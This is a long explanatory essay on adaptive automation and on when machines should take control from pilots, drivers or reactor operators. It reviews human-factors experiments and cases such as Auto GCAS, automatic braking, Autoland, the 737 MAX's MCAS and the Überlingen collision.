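People are "out of the loop" when a machine has been doing a task and they no longer follow it closely enough to take it back. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied people who navigated with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions.

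Besides checking less, people may lose feedback they used to get, and they read the machine's choices instead of working out their own. Endsley and Kiris thought this shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness. Someone who picks a route has to compare it with the alternatives, so they have some idea what to do if it is blocked. Endsley and Kiris also found that the loss depended heavily on how much control people kept, which is a matter of the level of automation rather than who switches it on.

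A machine that acts only with the operator's consent can have the same effect. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Some students found and repaired faults by hand. The others had one of three aids: the first diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the right actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the plan. The aids improved performance and lowered workload, but students who had used the third aid had trouble going back to manual work.

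An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, even found an advantage for a machine that acts by itself. It compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that made them unless the operator vetoed them. When the aid failed completely, people who had used the second kind did better by hand, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the two groups worked under different time pressure, and practice strongly affected the results, so this is weak evidence.

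In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people's awareness and their performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and selected actions. This is good evidence that automation can leave people less aware and less able to handle a failure, but not that machine-initiated automation makes these problems worse.

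Kaber and Endsley came closer to that question in an experiment published in 2004, in which people tracked and eliminated moving targets while watching a gauge. Automation switched on and off on a fixed schedule. *Adaptive Automation*, a review by O'Hara and Higgins (2020) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that awareness and performance on the targets depended mainly on the level of automation. Low levels gave the best performance and intermediate levels the best awareness, while the switching mainly affected workload and the gauge task. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis with a very similar design, tested 30 people and varied the share of time that automation was on from none to all. This share also had little effect on awareness compared with the level of automation.

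### Handing the job back to keep people alert

Supporters of adaptive automation hope that if people lose track of a task because they never do it, the machine can solve this by returning the task to them now and then.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with a simulated flight task in three 30-minute sessions. Participants did the tracking and fuel management themselves and watched for failures in the automation that monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, every group missed most of these failures. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only participants who had detected failures poorly did so. A control group kept the automation throughout. Once the automation was back on, the first two groups detected significantly more failures.

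The machine imposed this change, so the result counts in favour of machine initiative. People who have stopped paying attention may not realise it, and are unlikely to ask for ten minutes of extra work. But a simple timetable also worked, without any measurement of the person, so an airline could get much of the benefit by telling its pilots to fly by hand at set times. The experiment followed people for only 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it does not show how often they would need another.

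This evidence also shows little about skill, which fades over months. O'Hara and Higgins describe a study in which Ryser trained operators of a simulated chemical plant mostly by hand, mostly with high automation, or with a mix of the two. Those trained with the mix understood the automation's role best. This supports varied training, but the level of automation did not change while the operators were working. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, had planned for its operators to do normally automated tasks by hand from time to time. Such practice works best when little else is happening, but a machine that responds to workload tends to take tasks away when they are hard. A pilot could therefore get plenty of manual practice in easy conditions and almost none in difficult ones.

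### Switching every few seconds

A machine may switch a task back and forth even with a margin between the scores at which it takes the task and returns it, because resuming the task can raise the pilot's workload enough to trigger another takeover.

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, tested how pilots cope with frequent switching. Six pilots, averaging about 3,700 flying hours, did the usual tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks. In nine five-minute runs, tracking alternated between pilot and computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty.

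The pilots tracked best with the shortest cycle, and significantly better than with the 60-second one. Fuel management and monitoring did not change. The pilots tended to report more mental effort and time pressure with the 15-second cycle, but neither difference quite reached statistical significance. Most of the five pilots who answered the final questionnaire agreed that the automation had reduced their workload. The respondents also found the changes moderately distracting, and three said they could not track at their best straight after a handover.

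Scallen and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that very short cycles disrupt performance, and Inagaki later cited the experiment for that conclusion, but the tracking results suggest the opposite. When the researchers compared only the first 15 seconds after each automated spell, the length of the cycle made no difference to tracking. Errors must therefore have built up later in the longer manual spells. Pilots on the 15-second cycle never tracked long enough for this to happen.

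So the experiment gives some evidence that rapid switching is tiring, but none that it harms tracking. With only six pilots and five-minute runs, it could easily have missed an effect on the other tasks. The switches also came at regular intervals, whereas switches triggered by sensors would come at irregular ones.

Other results are mixed. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) found that short cycles benefited 24 non-pilots, with no ill effect when manual control returned. But "short" in this early research meant periods of about ten minutes. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment in which students played Tetris with an aid that showed where each piece would land. Turning the aid on or off interrupted the mental rotation the game requires. They also review a study by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues in which switching harmed performance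 when the task load was high.

The last result is the hardest to reconcile with Rouse's view that the machine should step in at exactly those times. It suggests that a takeover has to save enough work to make up for the interruption. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) likewise gives the drawbacks of handovers as the reason cycling is a problematic long-term strategy.

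Scallen and colleagues recommend a minimum time before a task can be switched again. This would stop the oscillation, but it could also keep the machine from acting in an emergency, so protective actions would need an exemption. Taylor and colleagues, cited by O'Hara and Higgins, suggest a slight delay before each switch so that the machine does not respond to a demand that has already passed.

### Trust in a machine that changes its behaviour

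Inagaki uses Lee and Moray's four dimensions of trust to explain the problem. People can trust that a machine follows the ordinary laws of nature, that its designers meant well, that it will perform consistently, and that they understand how it works. Adaptive automation rarely causes doubt about the first two. But it behaves differently in different circumstances, so it can look inconsistent to anyone who does not know its rules.

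Suppose a machine takes over target identification when a drone operator's workload score passes 70, but the operator believes it does so whenever five targets appear. The two usually happen together, so the operator has no reason to doubt this. If five targets then appear on a quiet day and the score stays at 55, the machine won't take over, and the operator will leave the targets unidentified, expecting the machine to identify them. This problem is worse when the machine starts the automation itself, because people who switch it on know when it started. They may still misunderstand what it does next, as the crew at Strasbourg probably did.

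Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied trust in automation that could take authority when time was short. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when people disagreed with it and it was right. When the automation took safety actions that people could not stop, they continued to trust it if it was completely reliable. They tended to trust it less if it was highly but not perfectly reliable.

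No system is completely reliable, so some loss of trust is likely wherever a machine can overrule people. The effect of disagreement is more troubling, because overruling someone is useful mainly when that person is wrong, which is when a correct intervention will look to them like a mistake. Explaining the intervention afterwards might help, as might a display that shows the danger beforehand.

Some evidence on trust favours machines that switch automation by themselves. In an experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman, which O'Hara and Higgins review, people trusted an aid slightly more when it came on only under high load than when it was always on. Calhoun and colleagues found slightly higher trust in fixed automation, but the difference was not significant.

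Too much trust may be the greater danger. *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) reports response times from a cruise-control experiment in which 20 students came to depend on an alert. On average, they took 1.62 seconds to start braking before they had the alert, 1.29 seconds with it and 2.63 seconds when it failed to sound. When the alert failed a second time for ten of them, they took 1.73 seconds, so the first failure had made them more watchful. But their ratings of the alert recovered quickly once it worked again, and Inagaki and colleagues doubt that the watchfulness lasts.

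Automatic braking could make such dependence worse if drivers relax because they expect the car to brake. Inagaki and colleagues explored this in a computer simulation. Two cars travelled at 100 km/h, 50 metres apart. The simulated driver became less alert after a run of smooth slowdowns and more alert after one that felt too close, which happened one time in ten. Then the car in front braked hard. The table gives the number of crashes in 5,000 trips:

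| | Driver relaxes after 10 smooth slowdowns | Driver relaxes after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 1,478 | 19 |
| Warning, then braking after two seconds | 1,280 | 7 |
| Warning and immediate braking | 0 | 0 |

If drivers relax slowly with only a warning but quickly with delayed automatic braking as a backup, adding the backup raises the number of simulated crashes from 19 to 1,280. Nobody measured how quickly real drivers relax, so this shows only what could happen. In the simulation, waiting two seconds for the driver to respond before braking caused no crashes when the cars were 80 metres apart.

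### When the car hands control back

Rouse wanted the machine to take work from people who are too busy, but in conditionally automated driving it gives work to people who may be doing something else. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this level 3 on its scale of driving automation, which is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's. The car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, and the driver does not have to watch the road. When the car reaches its limits or develops a fault, it signals the driver to take over.

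Drivers vary greatly in how long they take to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no urgency. At 120 km/h, a car travels almost 860 metres in the longer time. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 review of 129 experiments found that drivers respond faster in an emergency, if they have already practised a takeover, or if the request comes by sound or vibration instead of only on a screen. They respond more slowly if they are using a handheld phone or doing another task that takes their eyes off the road.

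A driver who has taken the wheel is not necessarily back in the loop. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Designers who measure only the first touch of the wheel will therefore allow too little time. Professional pilots can also struggle when they have to take over from automation. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice disrupted the airspeed readings. The crew's control inputs led to a stall, and everyone on board died.

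Inagaki and Sheridan criticised SAE's 2016 definition of level 3 because it did not provide for a driver who fails to respond to a request to take over. They compared four forms of this request, which Inagaki (2018) describes in lecture slides. In the simplest, the car asks the driver to take over within a certain number of seconds, then gives up control whether or not the driver has done so. In another, the car gives up control only after confirming that the driver has taken over. If the driver has not, the car tries to reach a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping at the roadside.

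Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the benefit if so, *b* the benefit of the car reaching safety by itself, and *c* the harm if nobody is driving. The expected values are

- simple request: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- request that waits for the driver: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The second is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*). With illustrative values of *p* = 0.9, *a* = 1, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 10, the four designs compare as follows:

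| Request | If the driver does not respond | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| "Take over; I will drive until you do" | Car keeps control and seeks safety | 0.98 |
| "Take over in time, or refuse" | Nobody drives, unless the driver has refused | 0.44 |
| "Take over in time" | Nobody drives | −0.10 |
| "Take over now; I am letting go" | Nobody drives | −2.44 |

The second row assumes that 5 per cent of drivers refuse, in which case the car seeks safety. The last row assumes that only 70 per cent take over, and that the benefit is 0.8 because they are rushed. Inagaki and Sheridan's ranking does not depend on these particular numbers. Inagaki concludes that level 3 with the simple request is not worth pursuing.

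The best design is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the car needs the driver's agreement before it hands over control. But the car may also keep driving or stop without that agreement. The two principles that conflict in Rouse's argument support each other here, because requiring the driver's consent to each change of control protects a sleeping driver only if the car may act while it waits for that consent.

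The proof assumes that the car can still reach safety when the driver does not respond. That may not hold if the car needs help because a sensor or the steering has failed, and stopping in a fast lane is dangerous anyway. Drivers may also respond less often if they know that the car can reach safety without them. This matters little with the illustrative numbers, because the design would score 0.8 even if drivers never responded. But if stopping were as bad as having nobody drive, the design would have no advantage.

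Whether the car keeps driving matters more than what its category is called, but the category is disputed. Inagaki and Sheridan disagree with engineers who would classify a car that always reaches safety as level 4, because the 2016 definition of level 4 does not expect the driver to respond at all. They think SAE left out a level between 3 and 4 that its 2014 version had included.

### Better notices and displays

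Inagaki experienced a badly timed handover while testing a car with steering assistance on a Tokyo expressway. He was gripping the wheel tightly to imitate a tense driver. The computer inferred from the forces on the wheel that he was not actively driving, and announced that it would return the steering to him. He heard a voice but did not catch the words. At the next gentle bend, he expected the car to steer, but it went straight and crossed the lane boundary.

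Inagaki and colleagues list five ways the car could have handled this. It could remark that the driver seems bored, ask whether to hand over control, announce that it will do so in a few seconds, report that it has just done so, or hand over silently. Inagaki had experienced the third. In ordinary driving, asking is best, because the car keeps steering if the driver misses the question. When an emergency leaves no time for an answer, the machine should announce its action as it begins. The car could also give the driver more time by slowing down while it asks the driver to take over.

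A spoken message is soon over, so the display should keep showing who is in control, and it should also show what the machine has detected. Inagaki gives the example of a car that pulls into the gap in front of a driver using adaptive cruise control. The driver may wait for the system to brake for that car when the system is still following the one further ahead. Marking the car the system is following would reveal the mistake in time for the driver to brake.

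People can also tell the machine what they intend to do. Greenstein and Revesman compared this dialogue with having a computer predict the person's actions from a model. According to Inagaki, dialogue gave better understanding and awareness but could add to workload, so it suits slow tasks best. At NuScale, for instance, the automation was to stop after each stage of reactor start-up so that operators could check the result before starting the next.

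## The record of machines that act without asking or overrule the person

A machine that acts without asking can do something the person has failed to do, such as braking, or stop the person from doing something, such as changing lanes. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared the two in driving-simulator experiments published in 2007 and 2008, using a computer that never misjudged the traffic or the driver. According to Inagaki and Sheridan, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, in which the car cancels the driver's steering to prevent an unsafe lane change.

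Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, give figures from what was probably part of the same work. Ten students drove at about 80 km/h on a simulated motorway while doing a sum every three seconds, which made them less aware of the traffic. Sometimes roadworks closed their lane just as a faster car entered their blind spot. At other times a car cut in ahead of them and braked hard. The table gives collisions in 20 encounters:

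| | No help | Warning | Machine acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the blind spot | 13 | 1 | 3 (cancels steering) |
| Car cuts in and brakes | 7 | 2 | 0 (brakes) |

The students rated warnings and machine action as equally effective in both situations. They found automatic braking as acceptable as a warning, but cancelled steering significantly less acceptable. Both machine actions are at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the scale does not explain what the students disliked about cancelled steering.

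Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people welcome a machine that does what they failed to do and resent one that forbids what they want to do. But the students could see the car that cut in and could not easily see the one in their blind spot, so when the wheel stopped working, they may have thought it was faulty. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, found that participants accepted machine initiative as long as it could not surprise them, which fits this second explanation at least as well as the first.

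The dislike also did not appear in every study. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) found hard protection as acceptable as a warning or soft protection, and better than soft protection at preventing collisions. A weakness of soft protection is that the driver has to work out why the wheel has become stiff. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) found that soft protection helped, but that drivers could lose some of the benefit by reasoning wrongly under uncertainty.

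### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on combat aircraft is the clearest success among machines that act when a person has failed to. Before it was introduced, most F-16 pilots who died had flown an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the share at 75 per cent.

The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent and the pilot does not respond, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then gives control back. The pilot can override it. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists the system's design requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on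 purpose, and they would have good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

The system avoids interrupting by waiting until almost the last moment. Suppose a fighter is diving at 250 metres a second, 40 degrees below the horizon. The height it loses in pulling out is roughly

*v*²(1 − cos γ) / ((*n* − 1)*g*),

where *v* is its speed, γ the dive angle, *n* the pull in multiples of gravity and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 g this is about 370 metres. If the aircraft needs a second to roll upright first, it loses another 160 metres. The computer therefore has to begin about 530 metres up, 3.3 seconds before impact. A warning that allowed the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound at about 850 metres, where a pilot may still be diving deliberately. By 530 metres, hardly any pilot would be continuing the dive on purpose.

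Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. The instructor estimated that the student had less than four seconds to live when the aircraft rolled itself upright and climbed. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder on the stick himself.

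In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm announced that Israel would fit Auto GCAS to its F-16s and said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Shapiro reports that the US Air Force had expected it to save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, so it has already exceeded that forecast. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

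The figure comes from the manufacturer, and the Air Force's count is higher. Cremedas (2022), in *Software Saves Lives*, quotes the Air Force's chief of aviation safety as crediting the system with saving 15 lives, apparently including three F-22 pilots. Lockheed Martin accepted only one of those three.

Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes all three cases. In 2020 a disoriented pilot over Alaska rolled almost upside down and dived at about 600 mph until the software pulled the aircraft out, which everyone counts as a save. In 2021 the software righted an F-22 whose pilot was searching for another aircraft and had not noticed that he was diving toward the sea. In 2016 it only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered by himself, so any save in that case came from the warning.

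Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the F-22's version, which enforces a fixed minimum height that the pilot sets. An aircraft can drop below that height without being about to crash. The F-16's version bases its limit on the terrain, so its activations are better evidence that a crash was near.

Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests before the system entered service. By the usual statistical rule, that gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 560. That assurance is more than enough when the alternative is near-certain death, but it would be far too weak for a system that acted often in ordinary flight.

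An Air Force engineer quoted by Cremedas remembers pilots objecting in meetings to a computer flying their aircraft, and says they now ask when they will get the system. They seem to have changed their minds after seeing recordings of saves and after losing friends whom the system might have saved.

### Automatic emergency braking

Japanese regulators at first kept car makers from using automatic brakes to their full potential, fearing that drivers would stop watching the road if the car could always save them. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, explains that the brakes came on too late to prevent a crash and only made it less severe.

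Inagaki doubted that drivers would come to rely on automatic emergency braking. A driver who leaves speed control to cruise control can use the spare attention for something else, such as finding the way. Emergency braking seldom happens and lasts only a few seconds, so relying on it frees no time for anything useful. The driver also rarely sees it work, and would be risking their life by relying on it. This argument is sensible, although people do risk their lives for very little benefit when they text while driving.

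Crash statistics are better evidence on automatic braking than fears or arguments about how drivers will respond to it, because they already include the effects of any change in driving. In January 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which car makers share data with the US road-safety regulator, reported that automatic braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49 per cent. The reduction rose from 46 per cent in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 per cent in those of 2021 to 2023. Even if the system has made drivers less careful, it has still reduced these crashes overall. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists fell by much less, about 9 per cent.

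Those figures compare having automatic braking with having no help. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, compared it with warnings in a 2017 paper. Warnings alone reduced crashes into the car ahead by 27 per cent, and warnings with automatic braking reduced them by 50 per cent. Her results agree with Inagaki and Sheridan's model.

Cicchino also found that cars with both warnings and automatic braking were 20 per cent more likely to be hit from behind by another car. Every such crash involves one car in front and one behind, so an average car is in each position about equally often. For every 100 crashes in which a car hits the one ahead and 100 in which it is hit from behind, the system would prevent 50 of the first kind and add 20 of the second. This is a clear gain, but a smaller one than the headline figure. The extra crashes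 may be partly due to chance, since cars with a simpler low-speed braking system had fewer crashes of this kind. Later systems may also brake more smoothly.

Cars sometimes brake automatically when they shouldn't. In 2022 the US regulator began investigating complaints that Honda Accords and CR-Vs had braked hard with nothing in front of them, and in 2024 it widened the inquiry to about three million vehicles. That year it also issued a rule requiring tests for false braking as well as for missed dangers. The car must drive over a steel plate in the road, and between two parked cars, without braking sharply. Both situations are familiar causes of false alarms, but a car that passes these tests can still brake wrongly in other situations.

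### Landing a plane and stopping a reactor

Garmin's Autoland is an emergency landing system for aircraft that US regulators first approved in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start by itself. It chooses an airport based on the weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, stops and shuts down the engine. A pilot can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

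Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft near Denver. But the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully capable of flying. They left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

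The machine started the change and two conscious pilots let it stand, which was not quite the rescue the designers had in mind. The pilots had many minutes to watch what the aircraft was doing, so this is an unusually good example of final authority that people could actually use. The message was a flaw because it misled air traffic controllers about who was on board and able to help. One landing is also too little evidence to estimate the system's reliability.

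Nuclear reactors have long had automatic shutdown. If certain measurements pass a limit, the control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, without any action by the operators. The operators can start a shutdown themselves, but designers make it hard to interrupt one that has begun. In many countries the safety systems must also work without operator action for a set period, commonly ten or thirty minutes, so that safety does not depend on what the operators do while they are still working out what has happened.

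The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows why that period is useful. The reactor shut down automatically, and emergency pumps soon began adding cooling water. Within minutes the operators, who had the authority to overrule the machine, cut the flow because a misleading instrument reading made them think the system had too much water. It was actually losing water through a stuck valve, and without enough cooling, part of the core melted.

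Reactor designers limit false shutdowns by voting. A typical system has four separate sensor channels and acts when two agree. Suppose each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at some moment, and a one in 100 chance of missing a real emergency, and that the channels err independently:

| | False shutdown | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
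| Two of four | about 6 in a million | about 4 in a million |

Adding sensors in this way reduces both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do. A false shutdown is also fairly harmless. It interrupts electricity production and puts some strain on the equipment, but it leaves the reactor in a safer state. An aircraft has no equivalent because it cannot stop in mid-air.

### Machines that resist the driver or pilot

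Lane-keeping systems can either supply an action or block one. When a driver drifts off the road, the car makes the correction that the driver failed to make. If the driver is steering around a cyclist, the same correction opposes the driver's intended action. The system often cannot distinguish between the two situations.

ANCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Australia and New Zealand, has received a growing number of complaints about lane support systems. In *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, Deylen, Terrell and colleagues sort the complaints into three groups: the car put people in danger, it was "taking over" the steering, or it reacted too strongly. Many of the drivers had switched the system off. Deylen and colleagues then analysed 655 tests of 28 vehicles to see what the unpopular systems had in common.

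Cars that drew complaints tended to turn the wheel both far and fast. A large but slow correction bothered people less. Some cars required more than 3.5 newton metres of torque to override, the limit in ANCAP's own ratings. Others stayed in the lane but then failed to straighten the wheel, which sent them towards the opposite edge. One car reacted to a seam in the tarmac.

Complaints come from people annoyed enough to write, so they do not show how common such experiences are. But drivers who switch lane-keeping off lose its safety benefit. Deylen and colleagues cite an estimate that lane-keeping systems could prevent 22 per cent of fatal crashes from unintended lane departure in Australia, which would cut deaths in light vehicles by about 12 per cent. Soft protection lets drivers overrule the car in the moment, yet some still switch it off altogether because of how it feels.

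Hard protection would prevent drivers from overpowering the car, but also from swerving when they need to. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, gives the example of a full petrol tanker that brakes suddenly, too close for the car behind to stop.

Airliners have used both approaches for decades. In normal operation, the computers of a modern Airbus will not let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g or raise the nose so far that the wings stall. In a Boeing 777 or 787, the controls become heavier near the limits, such as past about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who pushes harder can exceed them.

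Airbus's best argument for hard limits is that they let pilots react without holding back. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, without having to judge how close it is to a stall. On a Boeing, the pilot has to judge by feel how far to pull without stalling.

For the other side, people often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the Airbus limit. The recovery badly damaged the aircraft, but it landed and everyone survived. The case isn't decisive, because limits like Airbus's might have prevented the extreme roll that led to the dive, and a gentler recovery might also have worked.

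The 2009 landing of an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, after birds disabled both engines, also provides evidence for both sides. The captain flew more slowly than he should have, and the computers kept the wings from stalling. But US investigators found that the software reduced his final nose-up command just before the aircraft hit the water, so it landed harder than it might have.

Accident rates do not show which approach is better, because both makers' modern jets crash very rarely and differ in many other ways. The choice depends on whether pilots more often need to exceed a limit or exceed one by mistake. Mistakes are probably more common, but a hard limit also needs correct data every time it acts.

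### When the sensors are wrong

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when it pitched sharply down. It lost nearly 700 feet, and a smaller drop followed a few minutes later. The drops injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew, many of whom hit the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

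The computers had put the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. They estimate how close the aircraft is to a stall from its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The A330 measures this with three sensors, and its software had a filter to remove bad readings. The investigators reconstructed how the bad data got through:

1. A faulty unit began to send brief, very high readings for one sensor.
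2. When the software detected such a spike, it ignored the new data and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. It then went back to using current readings.
4. If another spike arrived at just that moment, the software accepted it as real.
5. The stall protection responded by commanding the nose down.

Redundant sensors did not help, because the error was in how the software combined their readings. The bureau knew of no other such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. No realistic amount of testing would have been likely to find the error by chance.

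In November 2014, voting failed in a different way on a Lufthansa A321. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in similar positions, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft descended about 4,000 feet while the crew held the stick back. They stopped the descent by switching off part of the air-data system, which made the computers drop the protection, but they had to work out this override with help from engineers on the ground. The calculation for reactors assumes that channels fail independently, which is not true when ice affects two sensors at once.

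The Boeing 737 MAX had much weaker defences against bad data. Its new engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the tail stabiliser. The original version used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and it activated even if that sensor's high reading was wrong. When the pilot corrected the movement with the trim switches, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

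On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after its sensor failed soon after takeoff, killing 157 people.

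Boeing aircraft supposedly give the pilot final authority, and formally these pilots had it. Two switches cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and a crew on the same Lion Air aircraft had used them successfully the day before. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crews did not know it existed. Pulling back on the control column, which stops other automatic movements of the stabiliser on a 737, did not stop MCAS. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. They seem to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

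Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and counter such a fault in about four seconds. A US House committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator in 2012. In the real flights, the bad sensor also set off several unrelated warnings, which made the cause harder to find. As at Nagoya, a pilot's natural reaction did not disconnect the automation.

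The corrected MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. All three changes were possible from the start, so the crashes are strong evidence against the original design but much weaker evidence against letting software act at all.

### Überlingen

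On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging at the same height over southern Germany. A controller who noticed the conflict late told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, TCAS, coordinated an escape, telling the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. Inagaki recounts that the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, but the Russian crew also descended. The TCAS advice was good, but because the system could only advise, it could not stop the Russian crew's descent. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, killing 71 people.

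If TCAS had been able to fly both aircraft, they would almost certainly have missed each other. But the Russian crew had a conflicting instruction from the controller responsible for separating them from other traffic, and their manuals were unclear about which to follow. The controller could not see what TCAS had advised. Clearer rules would have helped without any new automation, and international rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

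It was also reasonable to leave the manoeuvre to pilots because they have enough time if they follow TCAS promptly. Inagaki notes that TCAS gives its advice 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, while a collision warning in a car may leave only a few seconds. But pilots do not always follow the advice, and Airbus has since offered an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre and that the pilot can disconnect. Billings's exception for predefined situations could cover this autopilot.

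### Why some of these systems work

The successful systems have a good deal in common, and the original MCAS shares some of it:

| System | Task | Trigger | How the person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Pull up | Predicted path is about to meet the ground | Override it |
| Automatic braking | Brake | Collision is seconds away | Usually by steering or accelerating |
| Autoland | Land and stop | Someone presses the button, or the aircraft detects an emergency | Disconnect the autopilot |
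| Reactor shutdown | Stop the chain reaction | Enough sensor channels agree | Usually not until it is complete |
| Original MCAS | Push the nose down | One sensor shows a high angle | Trim repeatedly, or cut the power |

A narrow task helps because designers can test it thoroughly and people can learn what to expect, but it does not guarantee safety. MCAS had one of the narrowest tasks in the table. Autoland has the broadest, which is acceptable because a pilot who is able to fly has plenty of time to intervene.

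When a system triggers late, the person is less likely to have a good reason for what they are doing, and even a clumsy intervention is probably better than none. MCAS lacked this protection because it could act minutes after takeoff in an aircraft that was flying normally. The harm from a false activation therefore matters at least as much as its frequency, since a needless push towards the ground can kill everyone on board, whereas a needless pull-up only takes a few seconds of a fighter pilot's flight.

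The table supports Billings's demand for an override, with two qualifications. Reactors do well without one during a shutdown, because stopping is safe. Where stopping is not safe, an override has to match what people do instinctively under stress. A driver who steers away from a false obstacle overrides the system without needing to know that an override exists. The pilots of the 737 MAX had to diagnose the fault before they could use theirs, an effort Rouse thought busy people could not spare.

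This pattern comes from a handful of systems, and such features are easier to find after learning which systems worked. A better test would be to use the designs of the next few systems to predict how well they will work.

The record is also biased. When Auto GCAS saves a pilot, the aircraft has a recording, the pilot can describe what happened and the maker counts the save. If a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind hits it, the police may record only that the second driver was following too closely. If a driver has to fight the car's steering to get around a cyclist and passes safely, there is no record. For rare disasters the bias is reversed, because investigators spent years on two 737 MAX crashes while nobody counts the stalls that Airbus's limits have prevented.

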